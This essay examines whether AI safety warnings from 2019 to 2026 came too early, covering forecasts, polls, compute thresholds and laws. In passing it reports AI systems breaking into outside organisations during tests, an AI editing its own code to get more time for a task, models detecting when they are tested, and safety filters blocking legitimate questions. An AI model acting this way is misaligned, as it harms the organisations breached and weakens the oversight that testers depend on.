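OpenAI's 2019 warning about misuse was wrong about GPT-2, but it came true in a mild form with the model's successors about five years later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its newer models, though none had gained much of an audience. Delaying GPT-2's release did little harm, since anyone determined to have the model could build it. The damage to credibility lasted longer, because critics still bring up GPT-2 whenever a company holds back a model.

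### The two statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all jobs, or one day outnumber and outsmart humans. The letter, which lists more than 31,000 signatures, gives no date by which any of this would happen.

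No laboratory adopted the six-month pause that the letter requested. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months after its publication that he had not expected companies to stop. The letter's failure to bring about a pause doesn't show whether the danger it warned of was real.

A shorter statement followed in May, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said it was "not too early" to set up guardrails and institutions. The statement was also a call for caution. Separately, Hinton predicted that year that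 AI would be smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be judged wrong until 2043.

Some people who shared these fears thought the signatories had won attention too early. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, wrote in 2023 that the outreach might have been "too successful too soon". He thought that AI able to threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. If so, people would see AI's benefits and everyday harms, but no catastrophe. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 would start to look "a bit silly", much as *The Limits to Growth* does to many people now. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would be embarrassed just as the danger became acute.

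Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think the warnings were a mistake, since the work might need decades. He advised people to say plainly that nobody knew the date and that it might well be over ten years off, and to explain why the work had to start anyway. He urged them to stay on good terms with researchers who study bias and other present harms, because those researchers would probably look right in five years.

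One reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought the argument misjudged politics, because people who benefit from AI and see no large-scale harm will say that "doomers" slowed something wonderful. A third expected everyday harms to keep people uneasy, and pointed to a chatbot that had apparently encouraged a suicide.

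### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most famous warning with a date attached, is a story about a company that automates its own programming, then its own research, and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. It has one ending in which companies keep racing and humanity loses control, and another in which they slow down. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview the month after it was published. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and persistent critic of the AI industry, called it a "work of fiction".

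The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the forecasters' most likely year (the *mode*), which was earlier than the *median*, the year by which they gave the event an even chance of happening. If someone gives a 20 percent chance to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, and 10 percent each to 2029 and 2030, with the rest spread over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and that the team kept 2027 partly because the story would have been annoying to change.

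The table shows the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for when AI will at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except those in the last row, which are based on the shift of about a year and a half in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

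| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the scenario appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. They exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with the new median. Kokotajlo's median had still moved later by about two and a half years in nine months, and Lifland's by more than three.

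The forecasters also checked the scenario against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. The scenario had been right about the automation of coding in early 2026, nearly right about how far Chinese models would lag, and wrong that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of the year.

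Forecasters then moved their dates closer again. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. All the forecasters now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all office work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

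METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, so the dates could easily move again. But people who read in January that the forecasters had backed down, and never checked again, now believe that a warning failed, though the time it predicted has not yet arrived.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for naming a date but put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6 percent.

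### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned that the model was already very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore decided not to make the model generally available and instead gave access to companies and foundations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

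The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts Anthropic's evidence of danger with what OpenAI offered for GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had shown text samples and listed possible abuses. Anthropic could point to a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off, although he had also remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz.

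Nine weeks later Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stresses how quickly Anthropic went from treating such a model as too disruptive for any existing safeguards to selling one. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus describes the episode as the latest round of a "Scare, hype, release" routine. He points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark put their names to the GPT-2 announcement before helping to found Anthropic.

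The quick release doesn't show that the warning was false, because Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to offer such models widely once it could block their most dangerous uses. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a weaker model answers when a user asks Fable 5 about cybersecurity or biology. The nine weeks also gave defenders a head start. But Anthropic had not said in April how good the safeguards would have to be, so outsiders could not tell in June whether it had met a standard or lost patience.

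### The calls to slow down in September 2026

The next warnings followed real incidents. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that people had switched off some guardrails in these cases. Meta reported a similar incident in August.

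In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years at 10 percent. On 12 September Amodei, the company's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He warned that in six months to a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave no date but agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

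A few years without a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against some of these statements than others. Suppose a listener initially considers it equally likely that Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is right and that the true risk is zero. After ten years without a catastrophe, the listener should still give Hubinger's estimate a 47 percent chance of having been right. If Hubinger had said 90 percent, that chance should fall to 9 percent.

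The deadline for Amodei's prediction falls between March and September 2027, but the prediction will be hard to score. It concerns what AI agents might be able to do, so observers would have to test their abilities, not just wait for an attack. It also depends on what companies do in the meantime. If the internet survives, Amodei can credit the safeguards, while critics can say there was never any danger. Companies could make that dispute easier to settle by recording now which safeguards they add and what their models can do without them.

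### The charge of crying wolf

At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo argued that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

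A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum then looked for the failed predictions. The critics the writer checked had cited none, though some had treated calls for regulation as forecasts of doom. The writer also asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. The closest was a second-hand report that StopAI, a protest group, had once called even fairly small models an extinction risk. As for Guo's comparison, Victorian doctors did worry that rail travel drove passengers mad, but the writer found nobody who had expected trains to end the world.

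This check was useful but limited, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the writer's views. The standard was also so strict that it excused a lot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known AI pessimist, has repeatedly refused to give dates, so a year without disaster can't prove him wrong. As the writer admitted, people are entitled to be suspicious of a disaster that warners can postpone forever. One reader added that someone can say nothing literally false and still leave an audience with a false impression. The villagers near Phuket in 1998 supplied their own date, and newspaper readers who see the word "extinction" every few months may do the same.

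The writer's distinction between asking for precautions and predicting a disaster is sounder than the search. Another reader quoted a joke by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in which a villager who sees no wolves tells the person who wants to post a lookout to stop crying wolf. The writer also accepted that the charge against the movement will be fair if AI able to disempower humanity has not appeared within ten years.

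### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a subtler way for early alarms to do harm in an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect* argues from this case that the first person to raise any alarm about AI is the one most easily alarmed, who raises it too early. Others correctly dismiss the alarm because the technology is still weak, but they also learn to think the concern foolish, which makes it hard to raise again even after the technology has improved.

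Under the Lemoine effect, people stop listening to a subject, whoever raises it, whereas under the cry-wolf effect they lose trust in a source. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an early AI system from the company Sakana that tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. They argue that people used to expect such behaviour to serve as a warning, but that when it came it was too clumsy to frighten anyone, and researchers got used to it.

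Later events count against the strong version of this idea. Many people mocked the withholding of GPT-2, but seven years later experienced programmers took the withholding of Mythos Preview seriously because there were real flaws to examine. Even the subject Lemoine raised is being discussed again. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview includes an assessment of the model's welfare, which would have been hard to imagine from a leading company in 2022.

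A weaker version may still be true. Ridicule could delay attention by a few years without preventing it, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear that we will have only a few years. They also have a point that if each incident is only slightly worse than the last, no single one may seem to justify stopping.

### Warnings as marketing

Critics also suspect that AI companies profit from frightening people. OpenAI's Altman made that charge about Mythos in April, five months before he too called for slower development. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, develops the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. AI companies have to justify enormous investments, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. Saying that a technology could end civilisation implies that it can also handle routine office work. Serazio does not conclude that the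 danger is invented, but even a sincere warning can work as an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it.

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) is harsher. Jones, who writes for a British campaign against unchecked AI, complains that Coxon gave no evidence and little detail, and that reporters repeat round numbers such as 10 percent without asking where they come from. Jones considers AI-made bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure serious risks, so the campaign has its own reasons to want the public alarmed. But Jones argues that exaggeration by companies obscures these risks. When the next supposed catastrophe arrives, Jones writes, nobody will know whether it is real or whether a share sale "lurks around the corner".

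A commercial motive behind a warning is a reason to look for confirmation from people who have nothing to sell. The Mythos warning has such confirmation, since volunteer programmers and a government laboratory found the same thing. Coxon's resignation is some evidence of sincerity, because people don't usually promote a company by leaving it, but a sincere person can be mistaken. The forecasts of extinction have no equivalent confirmation. Many academics without shares in AI companies signed the 2023 statement, so it can't be dismissed as marketing, but their agreement isn't a measurement of the risk.

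### What has come true by December 2026

Jones writes that none of the industry's alarms has come to pass. The record is more mixed.

| What people warned of | Source of the warning | Date given | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced propaganda | OpenAI, 2019 | None | Real, but with little known influence |
| AI that exploits serious software flaws | Anthropic, April 2026 | Already present | True |
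| The loss of all jobs | Pause letter, 2023 | None | Nothing close to it |
| AI that can replace AI researchers | *AI 2027*, 2025 | Most likely 2027 | Not yet |
| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic, 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet |
| Agents able to take over the internet | Amodei, September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Not yet |
| Human extinction | Extinction statement, 2023 | None | No |

The warnings about hacking have been confirmed most clearly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models by having them attack imitation company networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to break through the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult network without help in every completed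 run. The computing for GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access. Even so, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to take over that network.

The July incidents show that AI systems can do damage outside their assigned tasks, as people had predicted for decades. The incidents fall far short of the lasting loss of control that the 2023 signatories feared. In 2025, hackers very likely working for the Chinese state used Anthropic's AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, but no AI-run attack has yet caused a catastrophe.

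The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job displacement in August 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The pause letter had asked about the loss of all jobs, so this is at most an early sign of that.

### Did people stop believing?

Public concern about AI barely fell in the quiet years after 2023, though it should have fallen if false alarms had weakened belief in the warnings. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. It was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. Serazio cites a June 2026 Pew survey in calling AI "deeply unpopular".

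Those figures mix extinction with privacy, jobs and everything else. The polling company YouGov has asked directly whether people worry that AI will end the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 37 percent in March 2025, which is the pattern a cry-wolf effect would produce. Three months later it was back up to 43 percent, although nothing close to a catastrophe had happened. Because the share can rise six points in three months, a nine-point fall over two years is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

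Neither poll measures whether people trust those who warn about AI. Someone can worry more about AI each year and still think that Amodei exaggerates. People can also worry about AI without treating it as a priority. The AI Futures Project had predicted that AI would rise among the public's priorities, and in August 2026 it counted this prediction as its biggest error because the results of the survey it was tracking had not changed.

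Politicians did lose interest for a while. In late 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, and President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. By February 2025 President Trump had revoked that order, and Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. This resembles what Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared, though it came three years earlier than in his timeline. But two reasons for the change don't depend on any warning having failed. A new party had taken office, and Vance argued mainly that regulation would strangle a promising industry.

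Trump's position shifted again in autumn 2026. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's appeal, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

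The president dismissed a warning but accepted part of it within two months, so he has not stopped listening for good. Events so far also support the reader who told Ó hÉigeartaigh that AI would be too impressive for the alarm of 2023 to look silly. But the test year is still 2028, and a long lull in AI progress before then could revive the charge that the alarm was silly.

### Old warnings or new evidence?

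Warnings and new capabilities have usually arrived together, so it is hard to tell which changed people's minds. American concern about AI jumped in 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading, GPT-4 came out and both open statements appeared. Trump's shift followed the September appeals, but it also followed the July break-ins and a meeting with AI executives at the White House on 29 September.

For months, the programmers who maintain free software received AI-written reports of security flaws that were obviously wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, recalls that the maintainers found these false alarms funny. Then, early in 2026, the reports became good. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was soon spending hours a day on AI-written reports. The maintainers noticed the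 change despite months of false alarms because they could check each report themselves, as air traffic controllers can check an alert against the radar.

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* likewise changed their dates mainly because of METR's measurement, not louder warnings. Among people who can examine the evidence, new capabilities seem to matter more than the memory of old warnings. Most voters and politicians can't examine it and have to decide whom to trust, so a reputation for false alarms would do the most harm among them.

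Past warnings may have mattered more through the institutions governments built. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, when political attention to the risk was at its peak and no model could do much damage. The institute then had more than two years to hire staff and design tests before Mythos Preview arrived. If ministers had waited until a model could break into a company network, they would have needed test results before work on the tests had begun.

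A survey could separate the two effects better than the history does. Researchers could remind a random half of the participants about the fuss over GPT-2 and the unheeded call for a pause, then show everyone the institute's December findings. If the reminded half took the findings less seriously, the difference would measure how much the early warnings had reduced the findings' credibility.

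## Pacing AI safety warnings and rules

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide when to regulate AI as well as how. Timing is difficult because AI changes quickly while evidence of its effects comes slowly. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contribute, calls this the *evidence dilemma*. In the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

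The 2025 edition described the risk of acting early a little differently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes its warning that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". A measure is unnecessary if the danger isn't real or is still far off, and ineffective if it would fail to stop the harm no matter when the measure took effect. Waiting can show that a measure is unnecessary, but it improves a badly designed one only if people learn something in the meantime.

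Waiting is risky because institutions are slow. Anthropic (2026) supported a laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Some decisions also can't be reversed. Once a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them.

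Calls for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that people used such calls to delay rules on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. Their paper, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recommends that the earliest AI rules focus on finding and studying risks, and lists 15 ways to do so. Such rules avoid much of the dilemma, because the evidence they produce is useful whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

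Political attention is brief and often follows a shock. In its first full year, the US National Science Foundation received $3.5 million, about a tenth of what its planners had wanted. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Congress passed a major education act within a year, and by 1959 the foundation's budget had tripled. But the US responded to Sputnik by racing the Soviet Union. People who wait for an AI disaster to win support for safety rules are assuming that politicians will respond by slowing down instead.

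One reason to wait is that distant risks are hard to see clearly, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness, which affects rules as much as research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. Early rules can also be hard to remove even if they don't work. And if a rule looks needless, opponents can cite it against the next one, as opponents of climate policy cite Y2K.

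### A ladder of measures

Governments can take some precautions without taking them all, because some cost far less than others. Suppose that, if a danger is real, each of three measures would prevent a separate loss of $100 billion. Requiring companies to publish safety tests and report incidents costs 0.1 percent of that loss, outside testing and tighter security cost 5 percent, and a long halt to development costs 50 percent. By the cost-loss rule, a measure is worth taking once the probability of harm is higher than the measure's cost as a percentage of the loss it would prevent.

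| Measure | Cost | Average gain if the danger has a 3% probability | Average gain at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing tests and reporting incidents | $0.1 billion | $2.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Outside testing and tighter security | $5 billion | −$2 billion | $5 billion |
| Long halt to development | $50 billion | −$47 billion | −$40 billion |

If the probability is 3 percent, only reporting is justified, but if it is 10 percent, outside testing is justified as well. People who disagree about the probability can therefore still agree on reporting, the least burdensome measure.

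The calculation changes if a precaution that proves needless makes people less willing to accept the next one. Call that damage K. It arises only if the harm does not come, so a measure that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth taking when

p > (C + K)/(L + K).

K can be estimated with a hypothetical later danger that has a 20 percent probability, against which outside testing would again cost $5 billion and prevent a $100 billion loss. Adopting the testing would be worth $15 billion on average, after its cost. K is then $1.2 billion if today's false alarm makes adoption 8 percentage points less likely, and $6 billion if it makes adoption 40 points less likely. In the British forecasting game, a run of false alarms cut what people would pay for protection by 8 percent, but false alarms outside the game may do more damage.

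Staying silent can also damage credibility, since Ripberger and colleagues found that missed events reduce trust. The last column of this table shows the results if a missed harm does the same $6 billion of damage as a false alarm, which changes the denominator to L + 2K.

| Lowest probability that justifies the measure | No lost credibility | K = $1.2 billion | K = $6 billion | K = $6 billion for misses too |
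|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 0.1% | 1.3% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Outside testing | 5% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| Long halt | 50% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 50% |

The smaller loss of credibility doesn't change the decisions at 3 and 10 percent. With the larger loss, a 3 percent danger no longer justifies even reporting, and a 10 percent danger justifies outside testing only if missed harms count too.

The table understates the case for less burdensome measures, however, because it assigns the same K to every measure. Far more people would remember a long halt that proved needless than a reporting rule that turned up nothing. If reporting does no damage to credibility, it is still worth requiring at any probability above 0.1 percent. Fear of looking foolish is therefore a poor reason to delay measures that few people would notice, though it is a reason to delay conspicuous ones.

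### Probabilities instead of dates

A warning that gives a range of dates with probabilities is harder to dismiss unfairly than one that names a single year. Ord gives AI that transforms the world a 20 percent chance of arriving before 2031 and a 50 percent chance before 2038, so it probably won't have arrived by 2031. If it hasn't, someone who accepted the forecast should lower the chance of it arriving before 2038 from 50 to 37.5 percent, but wouldn't have to call the forecast a false alarm.

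The Effective Altruism Forum writer who searched for failed AI predictions recommends stressing uncertainty and presenting proposed rules as protection against a possible, rather than certain, catastrophe. The writer also suggests, less confidently, spending less effort on exact dates, since plans for 2027 and 2028 would hardly differ.

One reader objected that hedged language rarely leads to urgent political action, and that overconfidence loses credibility only with technical experts. The history of Y2K and climate deadlines casts doubt on the second claim, because politicians and campaigners also remember failed predictions. Probabilities do have drawbacks, though. Headline writers can reduce a range to its earliest date, as they did with the IPCC's, and a low figure can reassure people who ought to act. Another commenter on the post complained that many people will accept a 10 percent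 chance of extinction. It may help to state both the probability and how high it must be to justify the burden of the precaution: "There is a 5 percent chance of this, and the precaution is worth taking above 1 percent."

### Quiet work and useful capacity

Experts can also work on a danger among themselves before they ask the public to worry. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The US government issued safety guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the work proved safer than people had feared. Biologists could start early because they ran the laboratories themselves, and the precautions were easy to loosen.

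Experts who work quietly can also leave the public out for too long. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by plans for a laboratory at Harvard, temporarily banned some recombinant DNA experiments. Experts can also be so quiet that nobody acts, as when Bob Bemer's warnings about two-digit years were largely ignored. AI researchers are in a weaker position than the biologists of 1974, because most don't control the companies they work for.

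Some preparations are useful whichever danger comes. Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model's hacking ability or biological knowledge. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends stronger public institutions for testing models, and AI tools for people who defend computer networks. Defenders could use these tools against human hackers even if AI agents never attacked anyone.

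The capacity to test AI models needs upkeep. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test that worked in 2024 may miss a dangerous ability now. A government can also keep collecting evidence to avoid a decision. To prevent that, it should say in advance which test results would lead to which rule.

### Compute thresholds

Many early AI rules sort models by *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in their training. For a language model the number is roughly

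operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

A company can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but it can't test a model's abilities until training has produced something to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. The table shows three compute thresholds that have been proposed or adopted. Its figures are partly estimates by the research group Epoch AI, because most companies don't publish their own.

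| Operations | Where the line appears | Models above it | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | A 2023 proposal by The Future Society, a nonprofit | GPT-3 (2020), Llama 2 (2023) | Wrote text and code, with no known catastrophe |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act (2024) | GPT-4 (2023), Llama 3.1 405B (2024), over 30 models by mid-2025 | Some helped with scams and propaganda, and from 2025 developers of several could not rule out that they would help novices make weapons |
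| 10^26 | US executive order (2023), California law (2025) | Grok 3 (2025), probably the leading models of 2026 | Some 2026 models found serious software flaws and broke into outside organisations |

The Future Society's proposal is the clearest case of mistiming. For models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations, it recommended outside audits, strict security, and a commitment to pause or withdraw any model that developers could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already let anyone download Llama 2 before the proposal appeared. In hindsight, 10^23 was far too low a threshold for such heavy requirements, and a critic later cited the proposal as an example of crying wolf. The Future Society had not predicted a catastrophe at that level, but a proposal can look silly even if it makes no prediction.

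The same threshold is reasonable for lighter duties. In 2025 the European Commission adopted 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. Heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations, where developers must also assess serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

Fixed compute thresholds go out of date for two opposite reasons. First, training runs keep growing, so a threshold can end up covering harmless models. The largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so raising a threshold tenfold delays when leading models cross it by only about a year and a half. Second, developers need less compute over time to reach the same capability, so a threshold can miss capable models. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level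 of language performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model in 2026 would need only about 4 × 10^23 operations to match one that took 10^25 in 2023.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models on many tests, but its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. A count of training operations also captures little of the improvement from refining models after their initial training and letting them compute for longer when they answer, which Bengio and colleagues describe as growing sources of recent progress.

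The American reporting threshold was well timed, but it failed because of an election rather than a bad forecast. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no known model had reached at the time. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok 3, probably the first publicly known model above the threshold, came out the next month.

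### Vetoed, passed and postponed

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, pay for yearly outside audits. The state could have sued them over disasters. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several members of Congress from California opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

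Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the veto is poor evidence that the bill came too early.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. Both bills use the same training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection to that threshold can't fully explain the veto. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it leaves out SB 1047's audits and special liability for disasters. This suggests that how much SB 1047 required of companies, and their resistance to it, mattered more than timing. The expert report that Newsom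 commissioned between the two bills may also have made a lighter law easier to defend.

The delay may have done harm. In July 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations during tests. California required incident reports at the time but not outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required from that year. Nobody can say whether an auditor would have noticed the weak controls.

The EU's delay does show mistiming, but of rules rather than a warning. Under its AI Act, most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to start in August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the standards were late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed starting them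 once the standards were ready, and by those dates at the latest, but legislators preferred fixed dates.

Lobbying also contributed to the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. But the EU did not postpone the main duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which had begun in August 2025, so the delay is not proof that Europe panicked about superintelligence.

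Legislators can also provide for a law to be corrected later. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions of the models and companies it covers. The European Commission can adjust its compute threshold without a new act. OpenAI's policy paper proposes starting with safeguards that most people accept and strengthening them as capabilities grow. But regular reviews give lobbyists repeated chances to weaken a rule, and officials who fear blame may keep a useless one, as managers did with Y2K checks. Legislators could guard against both by setting a date on which a rule ends unless the reviewers publish evidence for keeping it.

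### Promises that depend on a sign of danger

A *trigger-based commitment* is a promise to take a specific measure if a specific sign of danger appears. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree to the commitment, because the measure takes effect only once the sign appears. Neustadt and Fineberg suggested one for the 1976 swine flu vaccine, with a second outbreak as the sign. An AI company might promise to tighten security and monitor a model's use if the model can give beginners real help in making biological weapons.

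Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. Bengio and colleagues list the policies' triggers, which vary widely. Meta promised to stop development at its "critical" level, while the start-up Magic used scores on standard tests as its trigger. Unlike aviation or nuclear regulators, the companies seldom state how large a risk they will accept, and few outsiders check whether they comply with their own policies.

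Companies also have a reason to choose triggers they will seldom reach, because they fear falling behind. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* offers a simplified way to score early warnings, which could help outsiders notice such triggers.

Anthropic's policy of September 2023, the best-known early example, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more. That was sensible given how little it could foresee, but it meant nobody knew exactly what the company had promised.

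In May 2025 Anthropic adopted the next level of safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model without establishing that the model needed them. It added filters to block help with weapons of mass destruction, along with more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave its computers, so a thief would need a long time to copy the very large file of model weights. The filters required only moderate extra computing, though they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

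Such *precautionary safeguards* suit an uncertain danger because a company can practise using them before it has to rely on them. However, a commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post about that release, found it hard to distinguish a model that had reached the new level from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. If a company never settles which it was, outsiders can't tell whether the precaution was a correct warning or a false alarm.

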